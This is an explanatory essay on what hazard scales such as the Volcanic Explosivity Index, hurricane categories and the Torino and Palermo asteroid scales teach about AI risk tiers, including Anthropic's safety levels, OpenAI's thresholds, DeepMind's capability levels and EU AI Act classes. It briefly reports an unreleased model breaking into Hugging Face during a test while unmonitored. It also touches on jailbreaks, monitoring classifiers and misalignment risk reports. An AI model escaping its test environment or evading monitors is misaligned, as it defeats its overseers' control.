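# What hazard rating scales teach about communicating AI risk levels

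## What can a hazard scale rate?

A hazard rating scale sorts dangers into a few ordered levels and gives each level a number, a colour or a word. Storm forecasters place hurricanes in categories 1 to 5, astronomers rate possible asteroid impacts from 0 to 10, and volcano observatories publish alert levels. These specialists have measurements and uncertain judgements that few outsiders can interpret, but mayors, pilots and hotel owners may have to decide what to do the same day.

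Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish levels too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, numbers its sets of safeguards, and other companies and governments have their own tiers. People have used the older scales for decades and have sometimes seriously misread them. Learning from that experience requires first establishing what a given level describes, because "Level 3" can refer to a storm, a crater, a small chance of a collision or a set of security controls.

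### Hazard and risk

HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, explains the difference between a hazard and a risk using the example of water spilled in a room. The water is a hazard, a potential source of harm to anyone who walks through. Putting a barrier across the doorway reduces the risk, but the hazard remains. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from a professional body for safety officers, adds that mopping up the water removes both.

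The same room can illustrate the remaining terms. *Exposure* is who or what the hazard could harm, in this case the people, if any, who cross the floor. *Vulnerability* is whatever makes them easier to hurt, such as brittle bones or smooth soles. *Probability* is the chance that somebody slips within a stated time, and *severity* is how bad the fall would be, from a bruise to a broken hip. *Risk* combines all of these. Disaster planners apply the same words to whole cities. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, exposure means the people, housing and factories in hazard-prone areas.

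Suppose 1,000 people a day cross the wet floor, one in 10,000 of them slips and falls, and one fall in ten breaks a bone. The expected harm is 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.01 fractures a day, or one every 100 days. A barrier that lets only 50 people a day through cuts this to one every 2,000 days, even though the puddle is the same.

Official definitions differ on whether risk includes the severity of harm. HSA defines risk as the likelihood of harm alone, but then sorts risks partly by how bad the harm could be. It always rates exposure to airborne asbestos as high risk, for example, because a single exposure may cause fatal lung disease. IOSH includes severity in the definition itself. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), the standard wording of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, goes further and defines risk as potential losses over a specific period, "determined probabilistically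 as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". Capacity means the resources people have for managing the danger, such as a caretaker with a mop in the example. The UN wording gives no formula for combining these factors, but the wider sense of risk is still the better one to use, because the narrow one would treat a 1% chance of a bruise and a 1% chance of a wrecked city as equal risks.

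"Hazard" is also a broad word. UNDRR's *Hazard* includes human activities and technological failures, such as dam failures and chemical spills, alongside earthquakes, so an AI model's ability to help somebody make a weapon can reasonably count as one too. UNDRR characterises each hazard by its location, its intensity or magnitude, its frequency and its probability. A single digit can't convey all four, and they don't include how many people are exposed.

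### Four meanings of "level 3"

Suppose the manager of the building with the wet floor wants to post a number from 0 to 5 at the door. She could rate the last spill by its litres, the state of the pipe this morning from dry to gushing, the chance of a burst next month together with the damage it would do, or the precautions in force, from a yellow sign to a locked door. Each would be sensible, but a visitor who saw only a "3" could not tell which she had picked. Published scales also differ in which of these they rate.

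Hurricane categories describe the **size of an event**. Engineer Herbert Saffir and meteorologist Robert Simpson developed them in the early 1970s, according to the National Park Service's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale*. Category 3 begins at sustained winds of 111 miles per hour, whether the storm is over open ocean or a city.

A volcano alert level describes the **present state of a source** of harm. GNS Science (2024), which sets the level in New Zealand, states that it "is not a forecast of future activity". Level 3 means that a minor eruption is under way, and GeoNet, the country's hazard-monitoring service, warns that an eruption may occur at any level. In October 2025 scientists raised the level at the island volcano Whakaari/White Island only after a possible eruption had begun. The event lasted a few minutes and was over by the time 1News published *White Island alert raised after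 'possible eruption' unfolds* (2025).

Outsiders easily mistake such a number for a prediction. After a deadly eruption on the same island in 2019, the agency lowered the level while its own scientists thought another blast increasingly likely, which confused many observers, as The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reported. New Zealand's meaning also doesn't apply elsewhere. Volcano alerts have no international standard apart from the colour codes for aviation, according to *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, a notice from the World Organization of Volcano Observatories.

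The Torino scale for asteroids rates a **possible future event** that usually won't happen. In NASA's table, a 3 means a close encounter with at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localized destruction. New telescope observations will most likely lower the rating to 0, and the object merits attention from the public and officials only if the encounter is less than a decade away.

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) describe **precautions**. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the term means groups of technical and operational safeguards. Until October 2024, it also referred to the models themselves. The ASL-3 protections include automatic filters against dangerous uses, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. Anthropic keeps these protections in place for models that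 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, also explains ASLs as the policy's name for the mitigations it required.

In the wet floor analogy, ASL-3 rates the barrier. UNDRR calls the danger that remains behind a barrier *residual risk*, and nobody can infer it from the ASL. A capable model under strong safeguards may be safer or more dangerous than a weaker model under light ones, depending on how well each model's safeguards match its capabilities.

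A rating of 3 means such different things on different scales that reading one as another would be badly misleading. A category 3 hurricane is already blowing, a Torino 3 asteroid will most likely miss Earth, and an ASL-3 model may be in routine use by customers. A severity rating can be combined with a probability, as when forecasters give the chance that a storm will reach category 3 before landfall. The probability has to come from the forecast, because the category indicates only the storm's strength.

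### The Volcanic Explosivity Index

The Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) is the plainest size scale, though the public seldom encounters it in an emergency. The volcanologists Chris Newhall and Steve Self proposed it in *Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI)* (1982) to rank past eruptions by size. They noted that only the largest eruptions had a complete record back to the early nineteenth century, and that other important explosions went unrecorded before about 1960. They offered the index as a "semiquantitative compromise" and assigned a value to more than 8,000 eruptions.

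The VEI depends mainly on the volume of ash and rock fragments (tephra) that an eruption throws out. An eruption that produces less than 10,000 cubic metres rates 0. VEI 1 runs from there to a million cubic metres, where VEI 2 starts. This range is hundredfold because there is little reason to sort such small eruptions more finely. Each level from VEI 3 to VEI 8 starts at ten times the starting volume of the level below. Poland (2022), in *Volcanic Explosivity Index*, gives recent examples: La Soufrière on St. Vincent erupted about 0.1 cubic kilometres in 2021 (VEI 4), Mount St. Helens about 1 in 1980 (VEI 5) and Pinatubo in the Philippines about 10 in 1991 (VEI 6).

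Volcanologists consider more than volume when they rate an eruption. They also weigh the height of the eruption column, the duration, and verbal descriptions that range from "gentle" to "mega-colossal". Parícutin, the volcano that appeared in a Mexican cornfield in 1943, ejected 1.3 cubic kilometres of fragments, enough for a VEI 5, but it rates a 4 because the eruption lasted nine years and was never violently explosive. Poland notes that a geologist who had only the deposit and did not know the duration might well have rated it a 5. The January 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai was hard to rate because its plume was extraordinarily tall but its ash volume was more typical of a smaller eruption. Specialists settled on VEI 5, but eleven months later Poland still described the value as preliminary because nobody had fully analysed the surveys of the ocean floor.

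That delay is the first reason the index cannot serve as a warning. Tephra has to settle on the ground or seabed before anyone can measure it. The index also leaves out probability, date, exposure and vulnerability, so the same volume of ash gets the same rating beside a city as on an empty island. It can, however, supply a background rate. USGS's *VHP Photo Glossary* summarises the Smithsonian Institution's records up to 1994, which contain 3,477 explosive eruptions of VEI 2, 868 of VEI 3, 278 of VEI 4, 84 of VEI 5, 39 of VEI 6 and four of VEI 7 for the past 10,000 years. A planner can infer that a VEI 7 eruption happens about once every 2,500 years. Forecasting which volcano will produce the next one, and when, is a job for people who monitor volcanoes with instruments.

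The index is an incomplete guide even to the harm an eruption has already done. It doesn't count lava, so most eruptions in Hawaiʻi rate 0 or 1 however much ground they cover, and the National Park Service's *Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI)* calls the scale "not useful" for eruptions of that type. Volcanologists had hoped to use it to estimate effects on the climate. According to the USGS glossary, they soon learned that a critical factor was the amount of sulphur dioxide an eruption injects high into the atmosphere, which does not always match the eruption's size. Seismologists avoid some of this trouble by using both the Richter magnitude, which USGS says is based on the energy an earthquake releases, and the Modified Mercalli intensity, which is based on the damage people observe.

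### Ranks and ratios

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. The finishing places in a race are ordinal because the runner in second place beat the runner in third, whether by a stride or by a minute. New Zealand's volcano levels work the same way. A move from level 2 to 3 means that unrest has become an eruption, while a move from 3 to 4 means that a minor eruption has become a moderate one. These steps can't be compared in a common unit, because the first is a change in kind and the second is a change in size. Arithmetic on the levels is therefore meaningless. Level 4 is not twice level 2, and two volcanoes at levels 1 and 5 do not average out to a minor eruption. The same is true of ASLs, where a step up adds safeguards or makes them stricter.

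On a *logarithmic* scale, each step multiplies the measured quantity by a fixed factor. The VEI is roughly logarithmic, with a factor of ten, and so is the Palermo scale that asteroid specialists use among themselves. The three steps from VEI 2 to VEI 5 represent a thousandfold increase in erupted volume. The lower boundary rises by 9 million cubic metres between VEI 2 and VEI 3 and by 90 million between VEI 3 and VEI 4, so a reader who assumes the levels are evenly spaced will badly underestimate the top of the scale.

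Levels that rise by equal ratios in one quantity do not necessarily do so in others. The Smithsonian counts about three VEI 3 eruptions for every VEI 4, but nearly ten VEI 6 eruptions for every VEI 7. Unrecorded small eruptions may explain some of that difference. Deaths and damage depend on where the ash falls, so there is no reason to expect them to rise tenfold with each level.

Hurricane categories are a third arrangement, which divides a plain measurement, wind speed, into uneven bands. In the older version of the table that the National Park Service reproduces, category 2 spans 15 miles per hour, category 3 spans 20 and category 4 spans 25. Forecasters have since adjusted the upper boundaries slightly, but the bands remain unequal.

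Any scale with whole-number levels also hides differences within a level and exaggerates differences across the boundary between levels. The USGS glossary lists the 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, at somewhat over 100 cubic kilometres and the ancient eruption of Long Valley, in California, at 600, and both rate VEI 7. A Yellowstone eruption of about 1,000 cubic kilometres rates VEI 8. Long Valley shares Tambora's rating, though it was proportionally much closer in size to the Yellowstone eruption.

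The following table compares the scales by what they rate, who assigns the level, when, and for whom.

| Scale | What the level rates | Who assigns it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic Explosivity Index | Size of an explosive eruption | Volcanologists | After the eruption | Researchers who compare eruptions |
| Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale | Sustained wind speed of a storm | Weather forecasters | During the storm, and in forecasts of its course | The public and emergency managers |
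| New Zealand volcanic alert level | Present activity of a volcano | GNS Science | Whenever activity changes enough | Residents, visitors, emergency managers, infrastructure companies, media |
| Torino scale | Likelihood and consequences of a possible impact | Astronomers who monitor asteroids | Years or decades ahead, with revisions as observations come in | The public |
| AI Safety Levels | Safeguards around an AI model | Anthropic | While the company maintains the model | Anthropic's staff and readers of its published risk reports |

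## What do today's AI risk tiers measure?

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, in the last row of that table, come from the oldest *frontier safety framework*. Such a framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous abilities in its most advanced models to safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted frameworks too, and the European Union has since written risk classes into law. The tiers in these systems mostly measure a model's abilities, the protections around it or what it is used for, and seldom the chance that anyone will be harmed.

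### Anthropic's Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It took the idea of levels from biosafety, where laboratories take one of four grades of precaution depending on the germ they handle. The policy committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as enough skill in biology that it could help someone make a weapon. In the post that introduced version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had described AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 (ASL-2 and ASL-3) in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because the right safeguards for models several generations away were too hard to specify.

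In October 2024, Anthropic stopped applying the levels to models and introduced the *capability threshold*, an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model shows it or is expected to have it. Five months later it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, saying that the thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be dangerous in biology long before it can run a research programme, so one number for the whole model could not convey both facts.

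The content of a level can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the safeguards no longer had to stop them from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depended on many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the filters, than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change still made the ASL-3 security standard slightly weaker.

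Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic has amended it four times. The latest text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. It has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic can declare the research threshold met on expectation alone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how it did so in November 2026.

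Anthropic's policy now uses Safety Levels only as a name for protections that already exist. According to an appendix, Anthropic found a list of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and now prefers to set out what sort of argument a developer should make and which attackers that argument should cover. The policy therefore does not define ASL-4 controls for a future model. Instead, for each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The second column is more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

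The rewrite also introduced a public list of safety goals and Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether its assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in the company's governance, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose the same danger.

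### Two biology thresholds

Anthropic grades weapons risk with two thresholds, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its *system cards*, the test reports that accompany new models. CB-1, the threshold for the ASL-3 protections, concerns giving people with basic technical training help with known weapons.

CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace a scarce specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

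Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) placed a model above the higher threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with a weapon that threatened damage far beyond COVID-19. The revision three months later, in May 2026, requires more help from the model but sets a lower bar for the weapon's damage. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about, and that may well be right. But the change also means that "below the higher threshold" had a different meaning in March than in November.

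Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic had reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

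In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Each participant used the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. In the bacteriophage group, 13 of 16 people said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths group. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

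Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards closely, agreed with the verdict but disliked the method. He said Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, and he wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. His complaint about the method is reasonable, because anyone with a wind reading can check whether a storm has reached category 3, but nobody outside Anthropic can check CB-2 that way. One measure nearly doubled between two models, and the rating did not change. That may be correct, since saving time on a report falls far short of replacing a rare specialist, but readers have to take the judgement on trust.

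Neither threshold describes the barrier around a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A capability rating would be the same for both. The barrier around a single model can also change. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology filters on an earlier model, Fable 5, so that they blocked about 85% fewer requests, because they were stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that riskier areas such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

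Crossing CB-2 would require Anthropic to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early. Users might notice little change, because Anthropic already applies what it calls expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5. The industry-wide column is much stricter and calls for protection strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to reliably bypass the filters or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model.

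### The dispute over the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's case for version 3 starts from its experience with biology. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could not say for certain that it had crossed one, which left it with weak evidence for persuading them.

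Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND considers SL5, its security standard for stopping the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected the option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, because that would go against the spirit of the policy. It argues that if it stopped work while less careful developers carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

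However, Anthropic has dropped its firmest promise from the earlier versions, which was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay to meet the stricter standard mainly when it has clear evidence that it leads all competitors, or strong evidence that they all have good safety measures. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. These conditions are likely to make the promise weakest when competition is most intense, which is when outsiders would most want it.

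The new standard is also harder to check. An auditor can tick off a list of controls, but whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. External review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has cut important material from the public report. Even before the rewrite, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* found the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks underspecified and not conservative enough, though better than nothing. It argued that private commitments could not replace public policy. Anthropic now largely agrees on that point, and recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate.

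Anthropic stopped drawing up numbered levels years in advance and also dropped its unilateral promise. The trouble with the biology tests is a good reason for the first change but does little to justify the second, because the company could have kept the promise while judging safety by argument. The decision to drop it depends on whether a lone pause would make the world safer or merely let someone else take the lead, and tests of a model cannot settle that.

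Anthropic said explicitly in April 2026 that it remains free to stop even when no rule requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security work could keep up.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, came closer to grading risk. It graded models low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. Staff were to score a model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI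 policies, summarises these rules as limits on deployment or development "based on risk levels". The score after safeguards was a rough measure of residual risk, but it didn't account for how many people would attempt harm.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower grades and turned the others into capability thresholds. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

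An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI explained when it announced the 2025 version that the group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then assesses the risk that remains. That assessment informs the decision to release, but the grade reflects only capability.

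The staffing behind the grades is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Two of the 2025 changes drew criticism. OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In the old framework, a model was Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society as a whole has to respond to that danger but argued that OpenAI should still track it. Fortune (2025) reported objections to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under that clause, much as under Anthropic's current plans, the same grade can lead to different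 precautions depending on what another company has done.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes what led to the decision. An upcoming model, Astra, appeared to be close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and during a test another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what that model could do. Tiers of this kind have a weakness that a wind scale does not, because the precautions depend on an advance estimate of ability. If OpenAI rates a model too low, it also protects against it too little.

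OpenAI has since made closer monitoring compulsory when it trains its more capable models by trial and error. Automatic classifiers check every token, a small piece of text, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished replacement for the framework by early December. It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

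### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its tiers *critical capability levels*. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines them as the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. The framework was first published in May 2024 and had reached its third version by September 2025. Its levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and it takes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind added manipulation months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list, so the two developers evidently disagree about which hazards deserve a level.

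Most of these areas have a single level, which works more like a tripwire than a scale. Google tests its models against a lower alert threshold so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the level. If a model does reach the level, Google's own governance bodies review a *safety case* before the public release. A safety case is a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptably low. The model also needs tighter security against theft.

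Several of Google's definitions refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on probability, so these definitions are closer to describing risk than the word "capability" implies. Evaluators have to imagine who would use the model, for what, and how often they would succeed. But the published result is only whether the model has reached the level, and readers can easily overlook the condition "if nobody adds safeguards".

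### The European Union's legal classes

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sorts most systems by what people use them for. People usually describe it as having four categories:

- Unacceptable risk: practices the Act bans, such as social scoring and scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases.
- High risk: uses such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or marking exams, and safety components in certain products. Providers must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight.
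- Transparency risk: chatbots, whose makers must ensure people know they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes, which need a label.
- Minimal risk: everything else, including spam filters and most video games, with no new duties of this kind.

The Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity", but legislators judged whole classes of use instead of calculating that combination for each product. A provider normally works out which class its system falls into. A tool for sorting job applications is high-risk whether it works well or badly.

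Large models that can do many jobs don't fit a classification by use, so the Act has a separate class for *general-purpose models with systemic risk*. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a developer can contest the presumption. Providers in this class must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The number of operations is an indirect measure of ability, and ability is only one component of risk, but a developer can count operations before training finishes.

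Critics call such categories static because a product's class does not rise after a series of accidents or when its users grow from a thousand to a hundred million, and does not fall when the maker fixes a fault. The usual reply is that law needs fixed classes, because a company has to know its duties before it puts a product on the market, and a regulator can hardly fine it for breaking a rule that changed with last week's test results. Towns handle floods similarly, using a fixed zoning map to show builders where they may build and issuing a separate warning when the river rises.

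The reply is convincing for duties but much less so for information, because a zoning map doesn't help someone decide whether to leave tonight. The Act is also less rigid than the complaint implies. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold without a new law, and a system on the list can avoid the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task. But these revisions take months or years, and none of them shows the current level of danger.

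Developers maintain parallel sets of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, including those under the EU Act, and uses legal computing thresholds. The company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. A model can therefore be in the EU's systemic-risk class and below High under the Preparedness Framework without contradiction.

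### Why a tier makes a poor forecast

The systems differ most in what can change while the rating stays the same.

| Tier | What it grades | Who decides | What can change without moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | What a model could help people do | Anthropic | Safeguards, number of users |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Safeguards | Anthropic | The model's abilities |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | What a model could do | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | Safeguards, number of users |
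| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | What a model could do without safeguards | Google's governance bodies | Safeguards |
| EU classes by use | Purpose of a system | Legislators; the provider applies the rules | Quality of the system, number of users |
| EU systemic-risk class | Mainly computing used in training | Law and Commission; the provider notifies | Safeguards, later accidents |

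Someone who reads one of these ratings as a forecast of danger can easily rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse either model. Model A is above a capability threshold. Its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, and one in 50 of the remaining attempts succeeds. Model B is below the threshold and has no safeguards, and one in 1,000 attempts succeeds. Model A then leads to 1,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.2 successful misuses a year, and model B to 1,000 × 1 × 1/1,000 = 1. If each success does the same damage, the model with the lower rating is five times as harmful. These numbers are invented, and real success rates are the hardest part to estimate, but a capability tier reflects only one of the three factors, the chance that an attempt succeeds once it is past any safeguards.

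For the same reason, a high grade does not mean that disaster is close. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 while setting out the stronger safeguards Astra would need for release. The tiers also do not record past harm, which separate incident severity scales cover.

Anthropic publishes one rating of danger. Its Risk Reports have to discuss the risk that remains after safeguards. For misalignment, the possibility that models pursue goals their makers did not intend, they sum up the chance of catastrophic harm in a word or two. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases this assessment on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that monitoring would probably catch much of the harm. Anthropic has raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to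 greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic gives no probability for either rating, so readers can tell that the estimate rose but not by how much.

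## Can one number carry both probability and severity?

When astronomers can't rule out that an asteroid will hit Earth, they publish the odds and the date of the possible impact. They also combine the odds with the energy of the collision into a rating, using the Torino scale for the public and the Palermo scale among themselves. If combining probability and severity works anywhere, it should work for asteroids, because astronomers can make usable estimates of both from telescope observations and orbital mechanics.

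### The Torino chart

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the public scale. His first version, from the early and mid-1990s, did not catch on, according to The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*. Astronomers then embarrassed themselves by announcing that asteroid 1999 AN10 might hit Earth and quickly retracting the claim, the European Space Agency (ESA) recalled when it presented the new scale. A workshop in Turin adopted Binzel's revised version in June 1999. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) endorsed it the following month, MIT News reported.

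The scale is based on a chart that plots the probability of impact against the energy the object would release, in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). Both axes are logarithmic. Fulchignoni and Barucci (2005), in *NEO Impact Consequences and Hazards*, call the area between the axes the "hazard space". Binzel divided this space into regions and numbered them.

An astronomer rating an asteroid starts with its impact energy. Anything below 1 megaton rates 0, however likely the impact, on the assumption that the atmosphere will destroy it. From 1 to 100 megatons the danger is local destruction, from 100 to 100,000 regional devastation, and above that a global catastrophe. The lower cut-off is debatable. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 released about half a megaton and injured some 1,500 people, but it would have rated 0 even if astronomers had seen it coming.

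A collision with a probability above 99% counts as certain and rates 8, 9 or 10, depending on its energy. Between 1% and 99%, the possible levels are 3, 4, 5 and 7. Below 1%, sloping lines separate levels 0, 1, 2 and 6, so a bigger object reaches a given level at a lower probability. A thousandfold increase in energy lowers that probability a hundredfold. The table applies these rules to three sizes of object.

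| Energy of the impact | Level as the probability rises |
|---|---|
| 10 megatons | 0; 1 from about 1 in 2,200; 3 from 1%; 8 from 99% |
| 1,000 megatons | 0; 1 from about 1 in 46,000; 2 from about 1 in 460; 4 from 1%; 5 from about 22%; 9 from 99% |
| 1,000,000 megatons | 0; 1 from about 1 in 4.6 million; 2 from about 1 in 46,000; 6 from about 1 in 460; 7 from 1%; 10 from 99% |

### Why the levels are not a ladder

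No object can climb through all the levels. The smallest object in the table can only rate 0, 1, 3 or 8. Binzel made this point in Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* (2025), when the asteroid 2024 YR4 had recently stood at level 3. A higher probability of impact could not have moved it to level 4, which is for larger objects. A level 3 asteroid could become a 4 only if astronomers discovered that it was bigger than they had thought. If they had found that 2024 YR4 was on course for Earth, it would have gone straight to 8.

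A reader who assumes that each level is one step worse than the last will therefore make two mistakes. They will see a jump from 3 to 8 as a sudden worsening by five steps, though the probability may have been rising for weeks. They will also take a steady 3 to mean that nothing has changed, even though the odds may have gone from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, describe the scale as "semi-arbitrary", which is fair, since no physical change occurs when the probability reaches 1%.

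The intermediate levels are also temporary. An asteroid either hits or misses, so the final value for any encounter is 0, 8, 9 or 10, as Fulchignoni and Barucci note. A rating from 1 to 7 partly reflects how little astronomers know about the orbit so far.

The scale's treatment of time is confusing at first. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies says that the scale "does not consider the time remaining until the potential impact", but its descriptions of the levels, which astronomers reworded in 2005, mention time repeatedly. At levels 3 and 4, a potential impact merits public attention if it is less than ten years away. Governments may need contingency plans at level 5 if it is within a decade, and at level 6 if it is within three decades. The description of level 7 refers to the next century.

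On the Torino scale, the date of a possible encounter changes the advice attached to a level but not the level itself. Binzel, who designed the scale, recommended in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) that astronomers always report the number together with the date. He also conceded that there is "no unique or perfect translation" of the hazard into one dimension.

### The Palermo formula

Specialists needed a finer measure than the Torino scale. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) complained in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* that an asteroid gets the same Torino score whether it may arrive in 90 days or 90 years. They also disliked the scale's whole-number levels, which hide differences between hazards, as the levels of the Volcanic Explosivity Index do. Nearly all the possible impacts that astronomers detect rate Torino 0, so they can't use the scale to decide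 which of these objects to observe first.

Their alternative compares each possible impact with the ordinary danger from all other asteroids and comets:

PS = log<sub>10</sub>(P / (f × T)), where f = 0.03 × E<sup>−0.8</sup>

- PS is the Palermo value, which can be negative and has decimals.
- P is the probability of the impact in question, from 0 to 1.
- T is the number of years until it would happen.
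- E is its energy in megatons.
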